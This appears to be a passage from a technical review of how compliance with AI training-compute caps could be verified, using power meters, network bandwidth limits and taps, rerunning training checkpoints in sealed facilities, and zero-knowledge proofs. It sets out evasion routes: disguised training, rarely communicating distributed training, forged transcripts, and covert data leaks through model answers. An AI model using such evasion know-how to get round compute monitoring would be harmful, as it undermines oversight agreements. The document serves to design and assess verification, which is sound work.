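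A 1% rate over five-minute recordings means about three false alarms a day at each site, compared with 11,000 an hour. The verifier can reduce this further by combining recordings. Kimpson and colleagues give each recording a weight of 1/(2√p), where p is the share of permitted recordings that score at least as high. A recording at the top-1% mark gets a weight of 5, and one in the middle gets about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the weights as they come in and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000, which takes five recordings in a row at the top-1% mark. If the recordings are independent, a site doing only permitted work has at most a 0.1% chance of setting off the alarm, no matter how long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the alarm went off three times.

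These rates apply to the simulated inference, but real sites also run other loads whose power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with a cycle similar to training's, including customer requests that arrive at regular intervals and a chip's power controller. Several detectors, including classifiers that combined many features of the signal, labelled all five as training at least 97% of the time. A verifier could keep a list of known harmless cycles for each site, but the operator could then disguise a training run as one of them.

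A site meter may also miss a small training run at a large site. The smallest training run in the simulations used a fifth of the AI power. In the running example, 1,000 of the 100,000 chips could reach the cap in 289 days using about 1% of the power. To find a run like that, a verifier would probably need meters on individual rows or racks, and the additional meters would produce more false alarms.

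Operators also have legitimate reasons to smooth their power draw. The utility Southern Company limits swings at a data centre's grid connection to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. This range includes the whole band the tracker searches. An honest operator might install batteries to meet the limit, and large enough batteries would completely remove the rhythm from the power draw at the grid connection. The verifier could still find it with a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries, since they would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

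### How much disguised training is still caught

All four studies also tested training that was disguised as something else.

| Study | Main result | Caught with the hardest disguise tested | Cost of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Training 28–69% slower |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43% | Not reported |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of runs | 27% of five-minute recordings, 87% of runs within a day | 93% more compute |
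| Kimpson | All 188 hidden episodes | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | Not reported |

The classifier in the last row looks best, but Kimpson didn't test it against the disguise that had worked best against the two classifiers above it. The 43% comes from a deliberately bad case, in which the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier.

In Rahman and Tajdari's study, a classifier that had trained on examples of a disguise always caught it. On disguises it hadn't trained on, it averaged 92%. A verifier can train the classifier on a disguise only after discovering it. A state could develop a disguise in private and test it against a copy of the classifier, and the verifier might never get an example. Training spread over several chips seems harder to hide, since the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it on machines with up to eight chips.

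At the speeds Gargiulo and Kulp measured, disguising a training run that normally takes 29 days on 10,000 chips would lengthen it to between 40 and 94 days. The most effective disguise against the site meter doesn't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from each operation. In a small experiment, it needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality, which would turn 29 days into 56. Another disguise needed 267% more compute and hid the training less well. These figures come from small models, and nobody knows whether they hold for large ones.

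A longer run also gives the verifier more time to detect it. Against the most effective disguise, the combined test caught 44% of simulated runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would have escaped this test no matter how long they lasted.

### Why total energy says little about total compute

Checking a cap requires knowing how much computing a run used as well as what kind of work it was. An electricity meter measures the amount of computing poorly because the energy used per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on A100 chips, depending mainly on the number format.

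Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, its cost can lie anywhere between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The verifier has to accept any total that expensive but honest work could explain. If the work was in fact cheap, there is energy to spare for something hidden, as long as the chip also has time for it. The most that could go unnoticed, as a share of the chip's capacity, is the smaller of these two limits:

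energy limit = h × (r₁ − r₀) / c + P / (c × F)

time limit = (1 − h) × g

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses | 0.42 (worst case) |
| r₁, r₀ | highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| c | lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| P | uncertainty about the power the chip draws for other purposes | 41.2 watts |
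| F | the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers | 312 trillion operations per second |
| g | speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one | 2 |

With these values, both limits come to 1.16. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This is an upper bound that real schedules may never reach. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of workloads that used the same total energy. One workload in each pair contained hidden work, which used up to 41% of the chip's capacity.

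If the verifier can rerun the declared work on its own chips and measure its energy use, the bound falls from 1.16 to 0.34. This requires knowing the clock speed of the operator's chips, which nobody can yet reliably observe from outside. Without it, the bound stays at about 1. With all the favourable conditions the study considered combined, including an assumption about what the hidden work is, the bound falls to 0.059. If that figure applied to the whole example site, it would be about the same as Dean and Larsen's 6% error for compute records, which could hide several forbidden runs.

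Total energy is therefore a poor check on a compute cap. A verifier can learn more from the timing of the power draw, but about the type of work rather than the amount of compute.

### What the signal gives away, and how good the evidence is

A verifier can learn from a power trace that a site is probably training, when the training starts and stops, and how long each step takes. The verifier might also learn which sites are working together. When one training job runs across several campuses, their power draw follows the same rhythm, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which looks for this pattern in grid data.

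None of the detectors identifies the model, the training data or the purpose of the work. A forbidden run and a permitted safety experiment of the same size could produce nearly identical traces. Kimpson's detector flagged a run that did all the calculations of training but discarded every update, so no model had changed. These methods therefore suit a ban on training, or an inference-only rule, better than a cap, under which inspectors could use an alarm only to decide where to look.

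Very fast probes could reveal more than the operator agreed to disclose. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and even its weights. An operator would therefore have good reason to insist on a slow meter. Two readings a second are enough for the site-wide method, although a rival who saw them could still learn when a company had started its next large model.

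The evidence is still limited for a system that would have to cover whole data centres. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single H200, as did Kimpson and colleagues, whose test model had only 168 million weights. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight chips. The site-wide results come entirely from simulation, and Ko and Zhu couldn't check their model of training power against detailed measurements because data centre companies keep those private. Cheerla and Yogarathnam likewise found that almost all studies of these power swings use synthetic load profiles or ones derived from computer logs instead of detailed measurements. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record real training on many chips with an external meter, but don't yet have the hardware.

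## Monitoring and restricting network traffic

The chips in a large training run draw power in rhythm because they keep stopping to exchange data, which has to travel through cables. A verifier can limit how much data passes between small groups of chips, so that a large joint run becomes too slow to be worthwhile, or it can record the traffic and later make the operator explain it. Limiting traffic is simpler and reveals less information, but recording it can help enforce many more rules.

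### How much data training has to move

A large training run keeps many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips. In every step, the groups exchange gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how to change each weight. The groups average the gradients so that every copy changes in the same way.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the traffic for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. With two bytes for each number, the gradient comes to:

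671 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 1.34 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.34 terabytes (TB)

Each group sends and receives about that much in every step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is 134 gigabytes (GB) per second in each direction.

During inference, the copies have nothing to tell one another. Only prompts and answers enter and leave a group. A group of 72 chips, each producing at most about 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, needs:

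72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 megabytes (MB) per second

Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much traffic between groups. Both figures are rough, but the gap would still be wide if they were far off. The largest correction is for the formatting data sent with each token. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, allows about 250 bytes per token for the format that OpenAI uses to stream answers to customers, which would raise inference traffic to 180 MB per second and reduce the ratio to about 750. An operator could add this formatting after the tokens leave the group, though, so a limit needn't allow for it.

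Training and inference both need fast links within a group of chips, because one large model is spread over dozens of chips. A limit on network traffic can therefore apply only between groups.

### Capping the bandwidth between groups

The quickest measure is to disconnect the high-speed cables between server racks, which carry about 400 GB per second. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests doing this and leaving only links of about 100 MB per second. Simple devices on the remaining cables could then limit each rack to as little as 100 kilobytes (KB) per second. That figure is based on Google's reported traffic of 480 trillion tokens a month, which would average about 20 KB per second per rack if Google spread it evenly over all its AI chips.

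Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit on network traffic between two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers, while answering text questions sent about 10 KB per second. Of the inference jobs, image generation came closest to training traffic, with peaks of about 700 KB per second. They chose a limit of 1 MB per second, which no inference job exceeded once it was running. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so an agreement would need an exception for loading approved models, which sends data in only one direction.

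The monitoring software in this test ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivial to fake. A limiter in a separate box on the network cable would be harder to fool. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design, a hardware firm that works on AI verification, has built a prototype limiter from programmable network processors.

Even a perfect limiter has no effect on training inside one group. At the conversion used earlier, a rack of 72 GB200 chips is equivalent to about 180 H100s. Working alone, it would need 4.4 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only 161 days to reach 10^24 and less than two days to reach 10^22. A bandwidth limit could therefore help enforce a high compute cap, but would do little to enforce the lowest thresholds in the draft treaties. It also slows reinforcement learning less than pre-training, because reinforcement learning consists largely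 of inference.

### Training that communicates rarely

The estimate of 134 GB per second assumes that the groups exchange gradients after every step, which isn't necessary. In a method called DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 to 500 steps before the groups share how far their weights have moved. Developers can also compress these updates heavily.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo against their own limit, with an exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected it, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second. The test used a basic version of the method on four chips and did not spread the bursts out.

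The largest public runs of this kind are still well below the size of leading models:

- INTELLECT-1 (2024) has 10 billion weights. Its chips sustained 36–41% of their peak speed, compared with 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way. Very little computing time went to waste, although this doesn't show whether the model learned as much from each operation.
- Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and used about 20 groups of chips. They exchanged updates every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold. Nobody has compared it with the same model trained over fast links, so its efficiency loss is unknown.

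If Covenant-72B's recipe also worked for a model with 671 billion weights, each update would shrink to about 18 GB, and the groups would exchange one after every five minutes of computing. How this would affect a bandwidth limit depends heavily on where negotiators set it, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of more than 1,000. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by the verification technology company Lucid Computing, proposes the highest limit, which leaves room for customers who send many images.

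| Limit per group | Proposed in | Time to send a full gradient | Time to send a compressed update | Slowdown with compressed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB per second | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | 155 days | 2.1 days | About 600 times |
| 1 MB per second | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 16 days | 5 hours | About 60 times |
| 125 MB per second | Lucid Computing | 3 hours | 2.5 minutes | Almost none |

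With ordinary training, even the highest limit stretches a ten-second step to three hours. With compressed updates, the middle limit would stretch a 29-day run to nearly five years, still a strong deterrent, but the highest would barely slow it. The calculation favors the cheater by assuming only 20 groups. A leading developer would need thousands, and the recipe may not work at that scale. But these methods have improved quickly, so a limit that is safe when the parties sign may not stay safe.

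In addition to the limit, Lucid Computing's design uses a router that sends every incoming message to a randomly chosen rack. The design targets a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times Lucid's estimate for today's largest. Training such a model would take the memory of at least 16 racks, so the racks would constantly have to pass intermediate results to one another, which the random routing would make very wasteful.

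Lucid Computing puts the resulting slowdown at 350 times or more. The figure comes from an AI-generated appendix, which also gives a figure of 140 times if two unproven techniques work. The slowdown falls to 25 times if the operator can choose which racks sit behind which router, so the design needs an auditor to shuffle the racks. By the appendix's figures, a fleet of 720,000 chips could normally finish the run in four days. A 350-fold slowdown would extend that to almost four years, but a 25-fold slowdown would extend it to only 100 days, which a determined state might accept. Nobody has built the system yet, and Lucid Computing doesn't claim it would stop the training of models small enough for one rack.

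Rare communication also lets distant sites train one model together. If groups at two sites exchanged the full 1.34 TB once every 100 steps, each group would need about 11 gigabits (billion bits) per second on average. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Limiting the number of chips per site therefore doesn't limit the size of a training run, so the verifier has to add up the computing at all the sites that contributed. At declared sites, recorders on the outside links would register 1.34 TB leaving every 17 minutes, which the operator would have to explain.

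### Recording traffic and keeping the contents private

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep evidence for regulators, and telephone companies use them for wiretaps that the law requires. For AI, the main proposals work like this:

1. A splitter in the fibre-optic cable sends part of the light to a second fibre, which carries the same data.
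2. A simple device on the second fibre computes a hash of each batch of data packets.
3. The verifier receives the hashes, and both sides note the time.
4. The operator stores the original data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching data into a sealed evaluation facility, which checks it.

The hashes commit the operator to the traffic before it knows which parts the verifier will ask about. The verifier can check a small sample, however much traffic there is in total. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of hitting at least one misreported record (1 − 0.999^3200).

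Storage is affordable too. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens a second and stores 200 bytes for each token. That adds up to about 1.26 million terabytes a year. Hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site. Dropping the packaging would greatly reduce the amount of data to store.

Cankaya compares three places for the taps:

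| Position | What passes through | Cost as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Prompts, answers, commands from staff | Under 0.01% |
| Links between chips and storage | Training data, model files, saved checkpoints | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Fibre links between chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | About 0.2–1.5% |

The outside links are cheap to tap because they carry so little traffic. A site with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits of customer traffic per second. Even if the real total were 100 times higher, Cankaya estimates that the parts for tapping them would cost $885,000, compared with $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The estimate depends on the real total, which nobody outside the companies knows.

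Links between chips carry so much data that taps could record only random samples. Many of these links are also copper, and a splitter can't copy the signal on a copper link. Tapping copper would require help from the equipment makers and at least a year of preparation. Some of Google's systems join more than 9,000 chips, so a large training run could finish inside one system without sending any data through taps on the links between systems.

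### The Secure Gateway Device

The taps create a problem of trust, whoever supplies the hashing device. The operator will worry that a device from the verifier leaks secrets along with the hashes, and the verifier will worry that a device from the operator produces false hashes. A chip that both sides trust would solve this, but *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, advises against waiting for one. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

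The Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, needs no such chip because it lets each side watch the other's parts. It sits on the links between the data centre and the outside world, just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic. Outgoing data passes through several stages.

First, the device removes places where the operator could hide a message. Every packet header has some values that the sender may choose freely, such as the port number, which alone can carry about 15 bits per connection. A component called an active warden overwrites these values with random ones. To produce each random value, both sides' generators commit to a number and then reveal it, and the device combines the two. Neither side can steer the result, because each must commit before seeing the other's number. The warden also holds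 packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them can't carry a message either.

Next, a processor that the verifier trusts computes the hashes and sends them out on a separate fibre. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything on that fibre. The operator has the original data, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The hashes then pass through a timing device that the operator controls, so the verifier's processor can't signal through the timing of its messages. A second splitter, placed after the timing device, lets the verifier's processor check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes.

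The splitters and similar optical components are therefore the only parts that both sides must trust. A basic splitter is two strands of glass fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

The operator also risks the verifier guessing the data behind a hash. If each hash covered one packet containing a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look for a match. Hashing 100 packets together creates far too many combinations to try.

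The design has two large gaps. First, it assumes that data can leave the building only through the device, so someone has to guard against hidden radio transmitters, signals in the power lines and staff with storage drives. Second, the AI system's answers to customers can carry hidden data, because small variations in wording look innocent. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, even if the verifier recomputes a sample of the answers. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be copied out in less than three days. They expect more exact recomputation to reduce this leakage.

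The device's position at the edge of the data centre is also a weakness for verifying a limit on training, because a model can be trained entirely inside. The device only makes it harder to get a secretly trained model out. Cankaya would put smaller perimeters around groups of a few hundred inference chips, so that chips in different groups could cooperate only through a tap. A declared training run would need a perimeter around its whole cluster, or taps on the fast internal links.

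### What engineers have built

Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It should also fit existing chips and take weeks or months to install. Nobody has yet assembled the whole system. The Secure Gateway Device has a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly a ten-thousandth of the speed of one fast data-centre link. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

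Many of the parts needed to monitor and restrict network traffic exist separately. The German stock exchange uses 60 specialised devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built a fast active warden from a programmable network switch, but neither system had to satisfy two rival states at once.

Amodo Design has done the most practical work. Besides the bandwidth limiter, it has built prototype taps, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tests whether ordinary hardware can hash the traffic on a 400-gigabit-per-second link. A server with 32 processor cores kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but fell behind with the shortest packets. A much smaller network processor reached only about 162 gigabits per second because its memory was too slow. Using a full server for every link would take up a lot of space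 in a data centre, so Amodo Design plans to try reconfigurable chips next.

The choice of hash may be a bigger problem than the speed. The two fastest methods in the test need a secret key. The Secure Gateway Device requires the operator to recompute every hash, so the operator would also need the key and might be able to use it to prepare false data that gives the same hash. The one method tested without a key, BLAKE3, reached full speed only with packets of 9,000 bytes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a reconfigurable chip costing about $4,000 could run SHA-3, a standard hash that needs no key, at 400 gigabits per second.

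Much of the engineering remains to be done. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a hashing tap, cites a progress report by Amodo Design on the 17 pieces of work that taps and recomputation require. Amodo graded only four as active, and it graded seven as not on track.

### What the records show

A bandwidth limiter shows how much data passed and when. The hashes add very little until someone inspects the corresponding records. A hash doesn't show whether the data was a customer's question, a software update or part of a model, and the taps cut the traffic into arbitrary slices that rarely match whole files. Cankaya suggests that the operator label the hashes, for example as "an answer to a customer", so that the verifier can choose what to ask about, but these labels are only the operator's claims.

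If the operator then produces data that matches a hash, the verifier knows that this data crossed the cable at that time, but not what the chips did to produce it. The answer to a customer may have come from an undeclared model, or from the declared model while other chips in the same group were training something else. To find out, the verifier has to rerun the declared work and check whether the output is the same.

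It also has to work out how much computing all the declared work would have needed and compare that with the chips' capacity. Suppose the traffic from the example site's 100,000 chips accounts for 95% of their capacity. The unexplained 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could reach the cap of 10^25 FLOP in 58 days.

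## Checking a declared run by recomputation or cryptographic proof

A training run is a calculation, so anyone with the same starting point, data and code can repeat it and compare the results. Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so most proposals repeat only a random sample of it. A newer approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without showing the inputs. Checking such a proof takes seconds or minutes, but producing one for a large training run still takes far too much computation to be practical.

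### The training transcript

To make a run repeatable, the operator has to keep a training transcript. Shavit's version has three parts:

- the settings, including the code, the learning rate and the seed of the random-number generator
- the training data, batch by batch, in the order in which the model saw it
- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during the run

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a way to check such a transcript, called proof-of-learning. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, since only the party that trained it should have the intermediate checkpoints. Shavit adapts the idea to limits on training:

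1. The operator gives the verifier hashes of the whole transcript, which commit it to that version.
2. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random.
3. The verifier picks some segments of the run, each reaching from one checkpoint to the next.
4. A computer that both sides accept loads the first checkpoint of each segment, trains on the recorded batches, and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

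If a share ε of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − ε)^k

The same formula applies to samples of chips and network records. With ε = 1% and k = 300, it gives a detection probability of about 95%, however large the run is.

The cost depends on how often the operator saves a checkpoint. Take a run that reaches the cap of 10^25 FLOP with a model of 100 billion weights. A checkpoint usually includes two running averages for each weight as well as the weight itself, which at four bytes each makes 1.2 terabytes. At about €18 per terabyte, the hard-drive price behind the earlier estimate for storing network traffic, the options look like this:

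| Segments in the run | Cost of rerunning 300 | Storage for checkpoints | Price of the drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87,000 chip-days (30% of the run) | 1,200 terabytes | €21,000 |
| 10,000 | 8,700 chip-days (3%) | 12,000 terabytes | €210,000 |
| 100,000 | 870 chip-days (0.3%) | 120,000 terabytes | €2.1 million |

Storage costs little compared with the chips, so frequent checkpoints are probably worth the money. Shavit thinks operators would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one.

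The formula is too optimistic, however, when an operator can cheat with a single false segment. Suppose an operator trains a model for 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the cap, and cuts the middle half of the run out of the transcript. Only the segment that bridges the gap is false. If the transcript has 10,000 segments, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. But the weights will usually change much more across the gap than across an ordinary segment. Shavit suggests that the operator may have to disclose the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, so that the verifier can decide where to look. The verifier would then check the largest jumps as well as a random sample.

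### Why a rerun gives slightly different weights

An honest operator can fail the comparison, because the same calculation can give different results on different machines. Chips store numbers with limited precision and round as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format can't represent, so the chip rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

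Different chips add numbers in different orders, so they can return different results for the same calculation. In another small example from the same paper, Nvidia's L40S chip returned 0 and its A100 chip returned 0.0020 for the same multiplication. Such differences grow during training because each step builds on the last.

Honest recomputation can give slightly different results on different machines, so Jia and colleagues accepted any result within a small distance of the recorded checkpoint. The tolerance has to be wide enough to cover these differences, but a cheater can exploit it. Badash and colleagues point out that nobody has shown such tolerances to be safe against an adversary.

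Controlled rounding instead removes the differences between machines' results. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models in a higher precision than they needed and rounded the intermediate results, which removes most small differences. A few values lie so close to a rounding boundary that one machine would round up and another down, so the trainer shares its rounding decisions and the auditor copies them. This method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, for models of up to 117 million weights. However, the higher-precision arithmetic is slower, and the rounding decisions must be stored.

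*Hawkeye* does not require the operator to change the training run. Badash and colleagues used tests to work out the order in which Nvidia's chips add numbers and where they round, then wrote a program that imitates this on an ordinary processor. For three generations of chips, it reproduced the result of every matrix multiplication they tried, bit for bit, and using it requires knowing only which chip the operator used. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in training, but they did not reproduce a whole training run, and ordinary processors are much slower than AI chips.

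Cankaya has built a similar emulator for inference on a model with 4 billion weights. For an exact rerun, the operator would have to record the chip type, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the size of each batch. Cankaya expects this to add little overhead for the operator, but has not yet made the emulator efficient. Exact reruns of large-scale training look achievable, but no one has demonstrated them yet.

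### Forged transcripts

Later researchers found ways to forge transcripts that passed Jia and colleagues' original check. One weakness is the tolerance, since an invented update between neighbouring checkpoints can pass if they lie closer together than the tolerance. Shavit wrote in 2023 that the known defences were rules of thumb without a proof of security. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) still describes replaying checkpoints as needing little computation but giving only statistical guarantees.

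A limit on training is also harder to verify than ownership of a model. A model thief has only the finished weights and wants to forge a training transcript for less than the original training cost. An operator under a treaty can work from the true transcript and might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run on a convincing forgery.

Shavit suggests several countermeasures. To stop an operator from presenting one long run as several short ones, the agreement could require every run to start from random weights that an agreed generator produces from a short seed, so that anyone can recreate them. (An operator that fine-tunes an existing model would then have to include that model's transcript too.)

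The operator could also commit to its settings and the order of its data before training begins. It doesn't yet know which weights will result, so it can't choose false data that would lead to them. This works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data during the run.

The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so the operator has to commit to a transcript without knowing what the verifier will look for. Cankaya adds that the verifier can recheck old records with better software, so a forger has to anticipate tests that don't exist yet.

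### Rerunning secret work in a sealed facility

Whoever reruns a segment needs the weights, the data and the code, which the operator won't show to a rival. Shavit proposes a neutral cluster of chips with no permanent storage and no connection to the outside world. The verifier enters the hashes, and the operator enters the files. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, reruns the segment, and reports only "passed" or "failed". It can also run other agreed tests on the files, such as whether the total compute stayed under the cap.

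This requires a cluster that both sides trust, and Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree on one. In Cankaya's design for a sealed evaluation facility, each side brings its own machines:

1. The operator, the verifier and a third party each install a small cluster in an isolated room at the operator's data centre. The clusters have different hardware and software.
2. Optical splitters feed the same files to all three.
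3. Each cluster checks the hashes and reruns the work independently.
4. The results leave the room only if all three agree, and both sides see exactly what leaves.

The verifier can trust the answer because its own machine produced it. The operator can trust that machine not to leak secrets because it can send only output that matches the operator's own result. The answer has a fixed form, a short list of the hashes that passed, so data cannot be hidden in it as it could be in the wording of a long report.

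The clusters have to produce identical results on different hardware, which is another reason to want exact reruns. Each side also needs fast chips for the rerun, and these are too complex for anyone to check completely. Cankaya would therefore pair them with a much simpler processor that receives the operator's claimed result and compares it with the rerun's. The fast chips never receive the claimed result, so even if someone has tampered with them, they can't copy it and have to do the calculation to pass.

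Cankaya thinks the facility could be as small as three server racks, one for each party. That is enough for the example above if the operator saves checkpoints often. A rack of 72 GB200 chips would take 48 days to rerun 300 segments if the run were split into 10,000, but five days if it were split into 100,000. Rerunning the work on ordinary processors would take far longer.

There are precedents in nuclear arms control. Full measurements of a warhead's radiation would reveal its design to inspectors, so a system called CIVET analyses the radiation and gives them only a "go" or "no go".

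If the operator can't produce a file that matches its hash, it has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different result, the operator may have lied or there may have been a technical fault. If the three clusters give different results, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. A dishonest verifier could exploit this rule by making its cluster give a different result whenever, say, a certain bit of the weights is 1. Each such failure leaks one bit, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

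Even a few leaked bits could matter to the operator, because the verifier's machine has the real weights in its memory. The data it processed therefore has to be erased before anyone removes or repairs the machine. Running a delete command isn't convincing evidence of erasure, since tampered software could leave the data in place.

An inspector can use memory wiping to check that a machine isn't storing hidden data. The inspector fills the machine's entire memory and storage with random numbers, which can't be compressed, and then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen positions. If the machine has kept other data in 1% of that space, 1% of the random numbers will be missing, and 300 requests will reveal this 95% of the time. The inspector also requires quick answers, so that the machine can't fetch missing numbers from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while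 fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their solid-state drives would take several hours.

### What a zero-knowledge proof of training shows

A zero-knowledge proof would make the sealed facility unnecessary. The operator would produce the proof on its own computers and send it to the verifier, whose machines would not handle the operator's data.

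In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the operator publishes a hash of the starting weights, a commitment to the training data, and a description of the training program, including the method for updating the weights, the number format and the number of steps. A cryptographic proof then shows that running this program on this data from these starting weights gives final weights with a certain hash.

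The verifier doesn't see the weights or the data, but it learns how the operator trained the model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training process is often a trade secret, and that the proof has to encode it publicly. The proof usually discloses the model's architecture too. This disclosure is useful for checking a compute cap, because the verifier can calculate the total FLOP from the model's size and the number of training steps. An operator might still prefer a sealed facility, which could check the total without disclosing the method.

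*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can then ask for any calculation on the data or the weights, and the developer answers with another proof.

The proofs work because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 tables of numbers, A and B, gives the table C. Redoing the calculation takes a trillion multiplications of individual numbers. But a checker can pick a random column of numbers, r, and compare C × r with A × (B × r), which takes only 300 million multiplications. A false C would almost certainly fail this test. Proofs of training use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which works even when the checker can't see the tables. It reduces a claim about the sum of a billion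 terms to about 30 short rounds of random questions.

Some steps in a model, such as exponentials, don't reduce to adding and multiplying. For these, the operator proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct values. The operator also has to commit to the weights and all intermediate results in a way that lets it prove facts about them without revealing them. Making this commitment takes much longer than computing an ordinary hash.

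### How large a run anyone can prove

The first practical proofs of training, in 2023, covered only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Kaizen (2024) extended them to neural networks. It proves each training step and then, as *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains, combines the proofs of many steps into one short proof. The largest models since then are much bigger, but the proofs cover less of the training:

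| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One full training step | 10.1 million weights | 15 minutes, plus 4 for commitments |
| zkLoRA (2025) | One fine-tuning step with most weights frozen | 13 billion weights | 4 minutes, plus 9 for commitments |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | One test of a finished model | 13 billion weights | 2 minutes, plus commitments |

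*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved the largest training steps. The steps used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Each step processed a single text, and the proofs were generated on one A100 chip. Ordinary training changes all the weights and processes thousands of texts in each step.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a finished model's test score, although its title refers to a "proof of training". The developer commits to the model, an auditor chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This could help enforce a limit on capabilities, but it does not show how much computing the training took, because the proof does not cover training. The reported proving times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data, not times for one complete proof.

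For a compute cap, the overhead of proving a training step matters most. Xia and colleagues, including Taotao Wang, who had also worked on the original zkLoRA, measured its software again in November 2026. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it, depending on text length. They also quote an earlier estimate of about 1,000 times.

At the measured overheads, proving a whole run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy all 100,000 chips in the running example for 40 to 88 years. A frontier run is probably larger. Proving a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take 400 to 880 years. Even if the overhead were only 1,000 times, proving that run would take about 80 years.

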